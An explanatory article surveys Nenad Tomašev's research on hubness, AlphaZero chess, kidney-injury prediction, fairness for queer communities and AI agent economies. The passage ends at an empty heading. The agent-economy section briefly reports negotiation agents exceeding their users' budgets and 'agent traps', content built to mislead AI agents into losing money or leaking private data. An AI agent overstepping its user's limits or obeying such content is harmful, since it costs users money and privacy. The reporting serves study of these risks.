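# Nenad Tomašev on AI agent economies, fairness for queer communities and AI for social good

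## Who is Nenad Tomašev, and what did the early and chess research find?

Nenad Tomašev is a computer scientist at Google DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence (AI) laboratory. Tomašev's published work covers the geometry of large datasets, medicine, chess, fairness and the economics of AI systems, and nearly all of it has several authors.

Tomašev started out at the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory of the Jožef Stefan Institute in Ljubljana, Slovenia, and wrote a doctoral dissertation, dated 2013, on hubness, a peculiarity of high-dimensional data. Tomašev (2014), in *The Role Of Hubness in High-dimensional Data Analysis*, summarised the dissertation. Tomašev then moved into medical work, and the csauthors publication list *Nenad Tomasev* includes two papers from 2016 on the automated reading of retinal images and radiotherapy scans. The dblp bibliography *Nenad Tomasev* gives DeepMind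 in the UK as the affiliation, and in October 2024 Tomašev announced a promotion there to senior staff research scientist. Later papers include a study that predicted acute kidney injury in hospital patients, guidelines on AI for social good, an analysis of fairness for queer communities and a proposal for steering markets in which AI agents trade. Tomašev also co-wrote, with many others, the 2025 paper on the AI co-scientist, a research assistant that the Google Research staff profile *Pushmeet Kohli* describes as an agent based on large language models.

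Four terms recur in this work. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training uses examples to adjust the weights a little at a time until the network's outputs are closer to the desired ones, so nobody writes the rules by hand. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and taking actions with limited human direction. Alignment means making an AI system act as its users and society intend. In Tomašev's papers, artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do any task humans routinely do.

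### Hubs in high-dimensional data

Programs that recommend music or label photographs often turn each item into a list of numbers, treat the list as a point in a space with one dimension per number, and look up the k points nearest to a given item. This works as long as nearby items are relevant, but it can go wrong in spaces with many dimensions. *Preventing Hubness in Music Information Retrieval*, a project page of the Austrian Research Institute for Artificial Intelligence (OFAI), describes how certain "hub songs" crowd the recommendation lists and part of the collection becomes inaccessible.

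The effect has an exact measure. Write N_k(x) for the number of other points that have x among their k nearest neighbours. Each point has exactly k places in its own list, so n points hand out nk places between them, and the mean of N_k is always k. Only the spread can change. Take five points in a plane, with k = 1:

| Point | Position | Nearest neighbour | N₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | (0, 0) | A | 4 |
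| A | (0.9, 0) | H | 1 |
| B | (0, 1) | H | 0 |
| C | (−1, 0) | H | 0 |
| D | (0, −1) | H | 0 |

The mean is 5/5 = 1, as it must be, but H is the nearest neighbour of four of the five points, while B, C and D are the nearest neighbour of none. H is a hub, and B, C and D are "anti-hubs", which a nearest-neighbour search will never return.

Dimension limits how many other points can have a given point as their nearest neighbour. On a line the limit is two, one on each side. In a plane it is five, ignoring ties, and it rises quickly as dimensions are added. A higher limit allows hubs but does not by itself create them. In high dimensions, the distances between points also become more similar, so a point slightly closer than average to the centre of the data is slightly closer to almost every other point. These small differences determine which points appear on the nearest-neighbour lists, and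 the distribution of N_k develops a long tail. The effect depends on the data's intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which the data really vary, which can be much lower than the number of values recorded for each point.

Tomašev built on earlier work on the phenomenon by Miloš Radovanović, later a frequent co-author, and asked how a learning algorithm should handle it. One approach is to correct the distances, as OFAI's researchers did for music by rescaling the space until the hubs stopped dominating. In his Ljubljana dissertation, Tomašev mostly kept the hubs and modelled their behaviour.

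Tomašev's classification methods build on the k-nearest-neighbour rule, which labels a new item by a vote among its k nearest labelled examples. Suppose a photograph labelled "cat" appears in the neighbour lists of 100 training photographs, and 80 of those show dogs. The ordinary rule still counts it as a vote for "cat". Tomašev's methods record how often each training point appears as a neighbour of each class and use that record to vote, so this photograph would count mostly towards "dog". The h-FNN method uses fuzzy votes, which one neighbour can split between classes. NHBNN treats each neighbour's appearance as evidence in a Bayesian calculation. HIKNN also gives more weight to points that rarely appear as neighbours. A point that appears in N_k of n lists carries log₂(n/N_k) bits of information when it appears again, so a hub found in 500 of 1,000 lists carries one bit, while a point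 found in a single list carries about ten.

Hubs can be useful in clustering, the sorting of unlabelled data into groups. The standard K-means method represents each group by the average of its members. High-dimensional data are sparse, which makes groups hard to find, a problem that Tomašev, Radovanović and colleagues (2011) addressed in *The Role of Hubness in Clustering High-Dimensional Data*. The dissertation showed that in these data, points closer to the centre of their local cluster tend to have a higher N_k, so a hub can represent the group in place of the average. Some of the resulting algorithms always choose the strongest hubs, while others choose at random with odds that favour hubs, which helps the search for the best grouping.

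On many high-dimensional datasets, and on synthetic ones built to be hard, Tomašev reported statistically significant improvements over standard methods that ignore hubness. The gains extended to data with noisy labels and data with a rare class. More surprisingly, when one class was rare, its points caused a disproportionate share of the errors, an effect the dissertation named the curse of minority hubs. Statistical significance means only that the gains are unlikely to be due to chance, and the summary does not give their size. It also leaves scaling to very large datasets as future work, which matters for methods that need neighbour counts across the whole training set.

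### Chess under other rules

The chess research also deals with points in high-dimensional spaces, though here a neural network produces them. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself, with no human games to copy. Its network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible next move and a number between −1 and 1 that estimates the result. Guided by those outputs, Monte Carlo tree search explores many continuations and picks the move it has visited most. The games played this way become the network's next training data.

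Because AlphaZero needs only the rules, it can learn a game that nobody has played. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020), Tomašev, Ulrich Paquet and colleagues used this ability to test changes to chess, where professionals draw many games and play long stretches from home preparation. Tomašev and Paquet were joint first authors, and the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik was a co-author. The team trained a separate AlphaZero for classical chess and for each of nine variants, using a million training steps and identical settings. Each played 10,000 games against itself at about a second per move and 1,000 at a minute per move. The team chose the first 20 half-moves of each game at random, weighting each move by how often the search had visited it, because AlphaZero would otherwise repeat much the same game.

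The table gives White's score (one point for a win, half for a draw) and the estimated value of a queen in pawns.

| Variant | Rule change | White, 1 second | White, 1 minute | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | none | 51.8% | 50.8% | 9.5 |
| No-castling | no castling at all | 53.3% | 51.3% | 9.49 |
| No-castling (10) | no castling in the first 10 moves | 51.0% | 50.4% | 9.85 |
| Pawn one square | pawns never move two squares | 51.6% | 50.3% | 9.62 |
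| Stalemate=win | forcing stalemate wins | 53.0% | 51.1% | 8.96 |
| Torpedo | pawns may move two squares from anywhere | 56.8% | 54.0% | 7.12 |
| Semi-torpedo | pawns may also move two squares from the third rank | 53.6% | 50.9% | 8.3 |
| Pawn-back | pawns may retreat one square | 51.1% | 50.1% | 9.39 |
| Pawn-sideways | pawns may step sideways | 52.8% | 50.5% | 5.92 |
| Self-capture | players may take their own pieces | 52.6% | 50.8% | 9.42 |

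Torpedo, Semi-torpedo, No-castling and Stalemate=win produced the fewest draws at both speeds, but they also gave White the largest advantage. Torpedo and No-castling, the most decisive variants, had a slightly narrower range of opening play than classical chess, while the slow Pawn one square variant had by far the widest. In every variant, more thinking time led to more draws, which fits the guess that perfect play leads to a draw in all of them.

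Some of these differences are too small to be reliable. Even if nine in ten of the slow games were draws, a score from 1,000 games would have a sampling error of about half a percentage point, which is as large as the gap between classical and No-castling chess at a minute per move. Torpedo's lead of more than three points is well outside that error. To estimate piece values, the team fitted a simple formula that predicts the result from the difference in piece counts alone. For classical chess, it gave 3.05 pawns for a knight, 3.33 for a bishop, 5.63 for a rook and 9.5 for a queen. These are close to the textbook values of 3, 3, 5 and 9, which makes the more unusual results easier to believe, such as a knight being worth only 1.8 pawns when pawns can step sideways.

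None of this settles how people would fare. Tomašev and colleagues assumed that positions which are hard for AlphaZero to calculate may be hard for humans too, and they called for practical tests of that assumption. In an early trial, the first No-castling tournament, held in Chennai in January 2020, 89% of games were decisive. Kramnik's reading of the games did not always match the ranking. He judged the stalemate rule a minor change, since a defender can almost always hold without it, although that variant ranked among the four most decisive.

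### Human concepts inside the network

Kramnik could describe how AlphaZero played, but the games alone are not enough to show what its network computes when choosing a move. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), with Tomašev as third author, examined the network itself in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*. AlphaZero made a good test because it had never seen a human game, so if ideas such as king safety turned up in its network, it could not have copied them from human play.

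The chess research studied the network with probes. Each of the network's 20 main layers outputs 16,384 numbers, called activations. A probe is a second, much simpler model that predicts the value of one chess concept from a layer's activations z, using a weighted sum, w·z + b. For yes-or-no concepts, a further function turns the sum into a probability. The probe must be simple because the input already contains everything about the position, so a powerful enough probe could compute the concept from the placement of the pieces. A weighted sum that may use only a few of the activations can succeed only if the network has already done most of the computation.

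Many of the concepts came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine whose hand-written scoring function has separate terms for features such as threats, mobility and king safety. The team wrote 116 more, such as pins and forks. They took positions from 100,000 human games, trained each probe on up to 100,000 positions and tested it on 30,000 others. As controls, they trained some probes on the raw board instead of the activations and others to predict random numbers. Repeating this for every layer and for many saved stages of training showed which concepts became readable, in which layers and when.

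Many of the concepts became readable. From 64,000 training steps onwards, a probe reading the network after ten layers could account for more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's overall score. Accuracy for this score began to rise after 16,000 steps and levelled off at 128,000, while accuracy for many other concepts rose sharply from around 32,000. The network also carried information on whether the opponent threatened checkmate, which means it looks at least one move ahead without the search. A second training run gave similar results. The probes could not read some concepts, especially ones about pawns, but they may have missed these because they were restricted to few activations.

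A high probe score is evidence that the network contains the information in an accessible form, but it does not show that the network uses it. The network may contain something that only correlates with the human concept, and because the two also coincide in new positions, held-out test data cannot separate them. Researchers usually address this by changing the concept while holding everything else fixed and checking whether the output changes, but this is difficult in chess. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen that shields its own king. Moving the queen out of danger exposes the king to check, which changes a second concept. Researchers can edit the activations directly, but this may put the network into a state that no real position produces, in which case its output means little.

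The team did try to connect concepts to the network's evaluations by using the Stockfish terms to predict its estimate of the result. Material, the balance of pieces, mattered from about 16,000 training steps, and king safety, threats and mobility from 32,000. These findings are still correlations. Kramnik provided better support by looking at 100 games from each pairing of training stages before he had seen any of the measurements. He attributed the 16,000-step version's losses to a crude grasp of material, and the 32,000-step version's losses mainly to a weaker understanding of king safety. This is one expert's judgement, but he based it on the games themselves, and it agrees with the order found using the probes.

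In human chess, the choice of first move widened over five centuries. Early recorded games almost always open with the king's pawn, and variety rose from 0.33 bits before 1800 to 1.87 bits in top play at the end of the twentieth century. AlphaZero's choice narrowed instead, from an even spread over all 20 first moves (4.32 bits) to between 2.76 and 3.02 bits. Of four training runs, two ended with a strong preference for the Berlin Defence against the Ruy Lopez opening, and two preferred the older reply of a pawn move to a6.

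In the 2022 journal version, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, the team argued that finding human concepts in a self-taught system is a reason to expect them in a wider range of systems. However, the probes' accuracy for threats and for the balance of pieces peaked in early layers and then fell sharply, as if the network had already used the information. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found a similar fall in a different kind of network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but its deeper layers, which drive the stronger play, encoded them with only 50–65% accuracy.

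### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero found

A probe can only test for a concept that someone has already defined. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) built a different method to find any ideas in the deeper layers that chess players have no name for. Lisa Schut was the first of six authors and Tomašev the second.

The method treats a concept as a direction in the space of activations. It compares the line of play that AlphaZero's search rates best with a worse line from the same position. It then uses convex optimisation (a family of problems for which a computer can reliably find the best solution) to find a direction that uses few activations and along which the better line scores higher. This yields far more candidates than anyone could study, so the team filtered them twice. They first tested whether each concept could be taught, by training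 a weaker version of the network on positions that illustrate it and checking whether that version then chose better moves in new positions. They then tested for novelty, keeping directions that fit AlphaZero's games better than they fit human games.

Four grandmasters then took a three-phase test. They solved a set of positions unaided, saw AlphaZero's moves and calculations for those positions, and then solved new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four did better in the last phase than in the first.

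This evidence is suggestive but thin. If each player's score had been equally likely to rise or fall by chance, all four would still have risen one time in sixteen. Schut and colleagues describe no control group, so practice or an easier final set could account for some of the gain. A useful comparison would have been players who studied AlphaZero's calculations for positions with no concept in common and then took the same final test. The right answer was also defined as the move AlphaZero chose, so a grandmaster who had only picked up a feel for the kind of moves it plays would have scored better without learning any particular concept. The first filter is some evidence against that explanation, because a weaker network improved on new positions after training on the same kind of example, but it tested networks rather than people.

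*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), the version published in the journal PNAS, concludes that "machine-guided discovery and teaching is possible at the highest human level". Results from four players can support the claim that this is possible, but measuring how much a player gains, how long the gain lasts and whether it helps win games would require more players and a test beyond the puzzles.

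## How should AI serve the public, and whom do fairness tests miss?

AlphaZero could play as many games as its developers wanted, and every game ended in a clear result. Medical predictions are harder to test, and mistakes can hurt patients. In July 2019 the journal Nature published a DeepMind study, with Tomašev as first author, that used a neural network to predict acute kidney injury. This sudden loss of kidney function affects 10–20% of hospital patients. Doctors usually detect it from a rise in creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood, but by then the damage is often hard to reverse.

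### Predicting kidney injury

The team used anonymised records of 703,782 adults from the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals and clinics for military veterans. It divided each patient's history into six-hour blocks of test results, diagnosis codes and other entries. The network reads the blocks in order, keeping a summary of earlier ones, and repeatedly estimates the probability of kidney injury within the next 48 hours. If the probability passes a threshold, the system issues an alert.

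At the threshold the team reported, the network caught 55.8% of all episodes of kidney injury in hospital and 90.2% of those that later required dialysis. It gave two false alerts for every true one. About 49% of the false alerts came during hospital stays in which the patient did have a kidney injury, but not when the network predicted it.

Women made up only 6.38% of the patients, according to the trade publication DOTmed. The network caught 44.8% of episodes in women and 56.0% in men. In *Development and Validation of Transportable, Clinically Applicable and Scalable Machine Learning Models*, Cao (2024) tested the approach elsewhere because of this gap. DeepMind had not released its model, and the VA's computing platform lacked the chips needed to train a similar network efficiently, so Cao rebuilt a simpler version that DeepMind had also tried, a series of decision trees, each correcting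 the errors of those before it. The data covered 278,813 VA hospital stays and 165,359 at the University of Michigan, where half the patients were women.

Cao scored the model by AUC, the chance that it assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen period before a kidney injury than to one with no injury ahead. Guessing scores 50%. For injuries of any severity, the rebuilt model scored 82.0% at the VA and 84.7% at Michigan. DeepMind's decision trees scored 88.9%, but they used 3,599 variables while Cao's used 1,467, so Cao's lower scores do not show that DeepMind's original model fails. The difference between the sexes was small for injuries of any severity and much larger for severe ones, in which creatinine at least triples or the patient needs dialysis. Cao then added ten trees, trained on Michigan patients, to the original 160.

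| AUC for severe injury | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| VA, original trees | 71.1% | 83.9% |
| VA, with Michigan trees | 69.1% | 82.8% |
| Michigan, original trees | 76.3% | 82.7% |
| Michigan, with Michigan trees | 85.5% | 88.6% |

According to the University of Michigan's *An AI model predicting acute kidney injury works*, the extra training helped women at Michigan, but the gap grew slightly at the VA, which surprised Cao. If the only problem had been too few women in the original training data, the new data should have helped in both places. Cao also tested the model on Michigan women who resembled the VA's women in age, race and existing illness, and it performed about as well for them as for other Michigan women. Cao therefore suspects that the VA treats or monitors women differently. The result could also be due to chance, since only 88 of the 41,443 periods tested for VA women came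 before a severe injury.

The original model does not appear to have reached routine care. DeepMind's clinical lead, Dominic King, told Fortune (2019) that the company was discussing approval with regulators, and Health Data Management's *AI predicts deadly kidney disease up to 48 hours in advance* reported that the VA planned to explore clinical use in Palo Alto. Cao reported that the VA had not put the model into use. Kidney-injury models in general still have limited external validation and lack testing under realistic conditions, according to *Deep learning models for acute kidney injury prediction*. Even an accurate model might not improve care, since automated alerts sent at the onset of kidney injury do not seem to change its course, as Cao notes. A trial would have to show that earlier alerts lead to better care.

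### Who decides what counts as good?

Most charities have neither a huge dataset nor the backing of a wealthy laboratory, both of which the kidney study had. In *AI for social good*, Tomašev, Cornebise and colleagues (2020) proposed ten guidelines for partnerships between AI researchers and organisations that work towards the United Nations' 17 Sustainable Development Goals, which include ending poverty and achieving gender equality. The guidelines came out of a seminar attended by both researchers and such organisations.

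| Group | Guidelines |
|---|---|
| Use of AI | Keep expectations realistic; value simple solutions; make applications inclusive and accessible, and review them at every stage for ethics and human rights |
| Running a project | Set clear goals; build deep, long-term partnerships; align incentives and allow for each side's limits; earn trust; look for ways to cut costs |
| Data | Get the data ready for use; process them securely and respect privacy and human rights |

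The experience of Shaqodoon, a Somali organisation, shows why the first and last groups matter. It runs a telephone service on which people leave spoken feedback about local infrastructure projects, because an estimated 65% of the population cannot read or write. Shaqodoon wanted AI to pick out the complaints and thought it had up to 80,000 recordings to train a model, but only 72 had good labels in a usable format. The organisation and its technical partners scaled back their expectations, defined the categories they needed and began collecting better labels. This was sensible, but it did not produce a working system. The 2020 guidelines are based on expert discussion and a few chosen cases, with no comparison between projects that followed them and projects that did not.

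Moore (2019) raised a more basic objection in *AI for Not Bad*, arguing that the term "social good" is vague, gives too few criteria for judging a project and hides its side effects. Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2020), in *How to Design AI for Social Good*, also said that understanding of what makes AI socially good was limited, and offered seven ethical factors to improve it.

Tomašev and colleagues answer the objection only indirectly. They base their aims on the UN goals, use human rights law to set limits, and want the affected communities involved. Because progress on one goal can set back another, they ask for a net benefit across as many goals as possible, without avoidable harm to the rest.

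This prevents a company from simply declaring its own product good, but it doesn't settle cases where a product helps some people and harms others. For example, an irrigation tool might raise harvests upstream and dry out a fishing village downstream. Somebody has to weigh the extra grain against the lost fish, and the guidelines don't specify who, or whether the village can refuse. The goals' target on inclusion also has a gap, since it names age, sex, disability, race, ethnicity, origin, religion and economic status but leaves sexual orientation under "other status".

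### Why fairness tests need labels

Cao could compare women with men because hospital records list each patient's sex. In *Fairness for Unobserved Characteristics* (2021), Tomašev, McKee and colleagues considered what happens when records lack the relevant trait. Their main examples are sexual orientation and gender identity. They use "queer" for lesbian, gay, bisexual, transgender and asexual people, among others.

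Most fairness tests compare groups, which is a different problem from dividing resources fairly among the users of competing AI agents. Let Ŷ be a system's decision, with Ŷ = 1 meaning that it removes a post, for example. Let Y be the correct decision and A the group a person belongs to. Demographic parity requires the system to make the decision equally often for groups a and b:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

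Equalised odds allows the overall rates to differ if the groups really differ, but requires equal rates among people for whom the correct decision is the same:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for both y = 0 and y = 1

The kidney network failed the y = 1 half of this test because it caught a smaller share of real episodes in women. Both formulas contain A, so calculating either one requires knowing which group each person is in. This is rarely a problem for age and sex in medicine. For example, *Predicting mortality in critically ill patients* reports a difference of 0.08 in equalised odds between age groups, which can only be calculated with each patient's age.

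A constructed example shows how much can stay hidden. A filter checks 10,000 posts, all of which follow the rules, and wrongly removes 200.

| Author of post | Posts | Wrongly removed | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queer users | 500 | 100 | 20% |
| Other users | 9,500 | 100 | about 1% |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 200 | 2% |

The filter is about 19 times as likely to remove a queer user's post as another user's. It fails demographic parity, and because Y = 0 for every post, it also fails equalised odds. A company without labels for which users are queer sees only the bottom row, where the overall removal rate is 2%. Queer users could have lost none of their 500 posts, or 200 of them, and the overall rate could still be 2%.

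Labels are sometimes missing because the people who designed a dataset never thought to ask for them. In other cases the law restricts collection, or an answer could put someone in danger. Tomašev and colleagues add that orientation and gender identity can change over time and between social settings, so a fixed category may misdescribe a person even when the data are complete. They consider some of these traits "fundamentally unmeasurable". Collecting more data could fix the gaps left by designers who didn't ask, but it would do little to solve this measurement problem.

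### Where queer people stand to gain or lose

The 2021 paper reviews the areas of life where these gaps matter. The greatest danger is to privacy. In 2017, Stanford researchers trained a model on 35,326 facial images to guess people's sexual orientation and reported high accuracy. Critics found serious flaws in the method, but Tomašev and colleagues warn that models based on online behaviour could become accurate. Police in some countries already use dating apps to find and entrap gay people, and automated guessing would let them search whole populations. Inaccurate models can also do harm, because people wrongly marked as gay face the same policing. Researchers have proposed filters that slightly alter photographs or speech to conceal sensitive traits, but nobody has yet shown that these are robust.

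Researchers who study censorship try to reveal whose speech has been removed, rather than hide a trait as privacy tools do. One group used machine learning on 20 million tweets from Turkey and found that most of the censored ones were political. Similar work could document the removal of queer content, but nobody had done it on a large scale by 2021. But a government could use the same tools to find more content to remove.

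Language models and moderation systems can misjudge words whose meaning depends on context. "Queer" began as an insult, but many people now use it with pride, so a filter that reacts to the word alone will silence the people it should protect. In a 2019 study, a toxicity detector often rated drag queens as at least as offensive as white supremacists, and it rated words such as "gay" and "lesbian" as highly toxic. The constructed example involves the same kind of error. The researchers could find this error because they studied people who perform in public, which avoided outing anyone but left out queer people who are less visible. They also tested only one older detector, so the result cannot show how current language models behave.

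Queer people still need protection from abuse, and moderation at scale will probably involve some automation. The 2020 guidelines describe Troll Patrol, a project by Amnesty International and the company Element AI in which more than 6,500 volunteers sorted 288,000 tweets sent to 778 women in politics and journalism. From these, the team estimated that the women received 1.1 million toxic tweets in 2017, and that Black women were 84% more likely than white women to receive abuse. The team judged that a model could help trained moderators but was not ready to be used without them. Detecting abuse of transgender people can also conflict with their privacy. To recognise "deadnaming", the use of a name that someone has given up, a system has to know the old name, which the person may want to keep private.

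In health care, protecting patients' privacy can make unfairness impossible to measure. Researchers often remove HIV status and substance abuse from published data to protect patients' identities. A model trained on the remaining data may work worse for those patients, but no one can check. Such checks can uncover unequal performance. In validation, one system for finding people who would benefit from preventive HIV drugs identified 46.4% of future cases among men and none among women. Models may also work worse for transgender patients because they learn mostly from people who do not take hormone therapy. Among the more promising uses of AI is a simulator on which new helpline staff can practise, built by The Trevor Project, an American suicide-prevention charity for young queer people. Callers in distress do not interact with the model, though the charity was still evaluating the simulator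 in 2021.

Hiring systems can pick up old prejudices. Human graders give lower scores to a CV that mentions queer activities than to the same CV without them, and a model trained on those scores would learn to do the same. Breaking results down further also matters, because a single figure for "queer workers" can hide differences between groups. After US states passed laws against discrimination at work, gay men's hourly wages rose by 2.7% on average, while lesbian women's employment fell by 1.7%.

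### Collecting labels, guessing them or doing without

The most direct remedy is to ask people. With consent and good security, a company can use self-reported labels to calculate both formulas, at least for those who answer. But people who are open about their identity may live, write and suffer abuse differently from people who are not, so the results may be wrong for the users most at risk. A leak could also be catastrophic. Tomašev and colleagues cite work showing that methods meant to make a model fairer can reveal whose records were in the training data, and that this privacy loss is disproportionately greater for disadvantaged groups. They suggest combining fairness methods with differential privacy, which adds random noise so that the output barely depends on any one person's record. The noise makes estimates less precise for small groups, and queer users are usually a small group.

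Guessing the labels avoids having to ask, but it is worse in most other ways. Suppose a classifier is right for 90% of queer users and 90% of everyone else. Applied to the 10,000 posts above, it would flag 450 of the 500 by queer users and 950 by other people, so two-thirds of the flags would be wrong. If its errors were unrelated to the filter's, the filter would remove about 7% of flagged posts and 1% of the rest. The true rates are 20% and 1%, so the audit would greatly understate the gap, and the company would hold a list that outs some people and mislabels many more. Broad proxies, such as the topics a person follows, share this weakness and can build stereotypes into the definition of the group.

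Other methods use no labels. Individual fairness requires a system to treat similar people similarly, but someone has to define "similar", and the definition cannot include the missing trait. A decision is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group. Checking this requires a credible account of everything the trait affects, which is hard to build when nobody has recorded the trait.

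Tomašev and colleagues see more promise in two methods that aim to improve a model's worst results. Adversarially reweighted learning trains a second model to find examples on which the first does badly, then gives those examples more weight in the first model's training. The second model might detect that posts containing the word "lesbian" are often wrongly removed, without any information about who wrote them. The method cannot help a group whose members leave no pattern in the data, and if the pattern is strong, someone else could use it to identify them.

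Distributionally robust optimisation needs only a minimum group size. It trains the model to do as well as possible for the worst-off group of at least that size, whoever is in it. To guarantee that no group with 500 posts loses more than 5% of them, the filter can make at most 25 mistakes among all 10,000 posts, because in the worst case all of them would affect the same group. That is an error rate of 0.25%, an eighth of the original rate.

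A guarantee of this kind covers queer users without identifying them, and it covers other groups of the same size. It does not make the groups equal, since one of them could still suffer all 25 mistakes. It also does little for smaller groups, such as queer people of colour, who face more abuse than most. A group with only 25 posts could lose all of them. Both methods depend on knowing which removals were mistakes. If the human reviewers also think that drag queens' jokes are abusive, they will record the wrongful removals as correct, and neither method will detect them.

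That last weakness is a strong argument for the least technical remedy in the 2021 paper, involving queer people in designing and checking these systems. They can recognise a joke or a reclaimed insult that a reviewer has misread. The choice between methods should probably depend on how dangerous exposure would be. Where people can answer safely, a voluntary audit with tight security gives the best estimate of a gap, even if it misses some people. If exposure could mean prison, even a well-run database is hard to justify. A worst-case limit combined with advice from the community is then safer, although it leaves the actual size of the gap unknown.

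The same problem affects religion, disability and class, which are also often missing from data. *Manifestations of Xenophobia in AI Systems* (2022), a later paper from Tomašev's line of work, extends the concern to people others treat as foreign, many of whom lack legal protection. It calls for research beyond hate speech on social media.

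## How would an economy of AI agents work, and what could go wrong?

AI assistants that book travel, buy goods and arrange meetings for different people will sometimes compete for the same room, bargain or time slot. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini et al., 2024), a long report led by Google DeepMind, discusses this problem. Tomašev is one of its 57 authors and the first author of its chapter on well-being, which concerns how an assistant should serve its own user. According to the chapter, people's momentary choices can conflict with their long-term good, and companies have a commercial reason to satisfy those choices. Other chapters cover the effects on non-users.

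In an example from the chapter on cooperation, by Edward Hughes and three co-authors, Rita likes Japanese food, Robert prefers Italian, and their assistants have to agree on a restaurant. If Rita's assistant books a Japanese restaurant first and refuses to change, Robert has to give way. Each user gains from an assistant that commits faster and more firmly than the others, but everyone may lose if all assistants do this. The chapter on access adds that some people will have a worse assistant, or none. Both problems are central to the paper on agent markets that Tomašev led the following year, though Tomašev is not a named author of either chapter.

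### Sandbox economies and their boundaries

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) defines a "sandbox economy" as a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade with one another. In one example, two assistants try to book the same holiday accommodation. One user cares most about the beach and the other about public transport. One assistant can let the other have the booking in return for digital currency, then spend it on something its user cares about more. Agents could also share credit for their work. If one agent answers a question with help from a second, which consulted a third, all three would receive some of the credit, which rewards agents for specialising in work they do well.

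The paper classifies these economies by origin and permeability. An economy can arise spontaneously as people adopt agents, or someone can build it intentionally. Its permeability is how much events inside it affect the human economy, and vice versa. Real cases would fall between the extremes in the table.

| Origin | Permeable | Impermeable |
|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous | Agents simply join the human economy | Practical obstacles happen to keep agents' trade separate |
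| Intentional | A designed market has controlled links to ordinary money and goods | A sealed market allows safe experiments |

Tomašev and colleagues expect a spontaneous and permeable agent economy to emerge if current trends continue. Companies are already deploying agents in many industries, and new common protocols let them exchange messages and use outside tools. Trade between agents can grow this way without anyone deciding to create a market.

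No single company or government can set how permeable the boundaries are, because that depends on what everyone else allows. Suppose a hundred firms let their agents trade freely and one bank cuts its agents off. The bank loses business at once, but a crash among the other agents can still reach it through its customers. Every firm might prefer a safer market, yet each has a reason to wait for the others to act first. This collective-action problem makes it hard to intentionally design an economy with tighter boundaries.

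An agent economy completely sealed off from the human one would be useless to people, so the aim is to insulate it partially. One option is to give agents a special currency, with limits and human checks on exchanging it for ordinary money. A crash in the agents' markets would then be less likely to harm people's savings. This protection would weaken as more of the world's business moved into the agent economy.

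### Crashes, unequal agents and lost jobs

The standard example of the danger of fast automated markets is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. US share indices began to fall rapidly at 2.32 pm, and within 15 minutes about a trillion dollars of market value had disappeared. An automatic halt stopped the cycle of selling, and the indices regained most of the loss within another 20 minutes. Many experts blame trading algorithms that reacted to one another. In a permeable economy, a similar crash among agents could spread to ordinary businesses.

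Agents that run on the same model may be especially likely to act alike. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports a test in which groups of nine agents divided requests between two resources, A and B. A group could finish eight jobs if at least six requests went to A and at least two to B. When all nine agents saw the same number in their instructions, 17 of 24 groups sent every request to A and finished six jobs. The other seven groups sent at most two requests to A and finished two to four jobs. When each agent in a group saw a different number, nine of the 24 groups finished all eight jobs, although the total number of requests to A across all groups hardly changed. The test used a single model and a simple task, but it shows how identical reactions can waste capacity even when the average choice is reasonable.

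Agents could also bargain far more often than people do. Tomašev and colleagues call this high-frequency negotiation, after high-frequency share trading, and think people may want ever faster bargaining in the hope of better deals. But more rounds do not always help. In the simulated supply chains of *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), language-model agents reached a deal 98.9% of the time but took about three rounds, compared with 1.25 for perfectly rational bargainers. The agents captured 95.4% of the possible gains before losses from delay were subtracted and only 66.2% afterwards, compared with 96.4% for the rational bargainers. Very fast agents might lose less in each round, so the loss in a real market would depend on how much delay reduces the gains.

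In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much money users lose when their agent is weaker than the other side's. Nine language models took turns as buyers and sellers of real electronics, vehicles and property. The buyer's agent knew the retail price and its user's budget, but only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost. Compared with sales in which both sides used the strong model DeepSeek-R1, buyers with weaker agents paid 1–2% more, and sellers with weaker agents received 7–14% less. The average sale was worth over $1.4 million, so these percentages mostly reflect the most expensive items.

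Tomašev and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence for a feedback loop in which wealth buys better agents and better agents bring in more wealth. The experiment supports the claim that better agents get better deals, but it did not follow anyone's wealth over time. The larger losses fell on sellers, which suggests that a small shop with a cheap agent could lose more than a shopper with one. Some agents also broke their instructions. The small model Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its budget nearly 12% of the time overall, and some buyers' agents revealed a generous budget and then paid more than the retail price. All nine models are now old, so current agents may make fewer of these mistakes.

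*MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) reports no consistent link between a model's size and its bargaining success, though it found one within Google's Gemini series. Buyers did worse under a monopoly whichever model they used. Competition between sellers might therefore protect buyers more than a bigger model would.

The paper draws on research by the economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor showing that earlier automation often replaced routine tasks and reduced middle-wage work. Agents that can reason and communicate could extend this to accounting, paralegal work and software development. New jobs may appear eventually, but wages could fall in the meantime while the owners of capital gain. A separate currency for agents would do little to prevent this, because a firm that replaces its accountant with an agent affects the human economy whatever currency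 the agents use among themselves.

People can also design online content to mislead AI agents. Tomašev and colleagues call such content "agent traps", and it could lose users money or expose their private information.

### Equal budgets and the envy test

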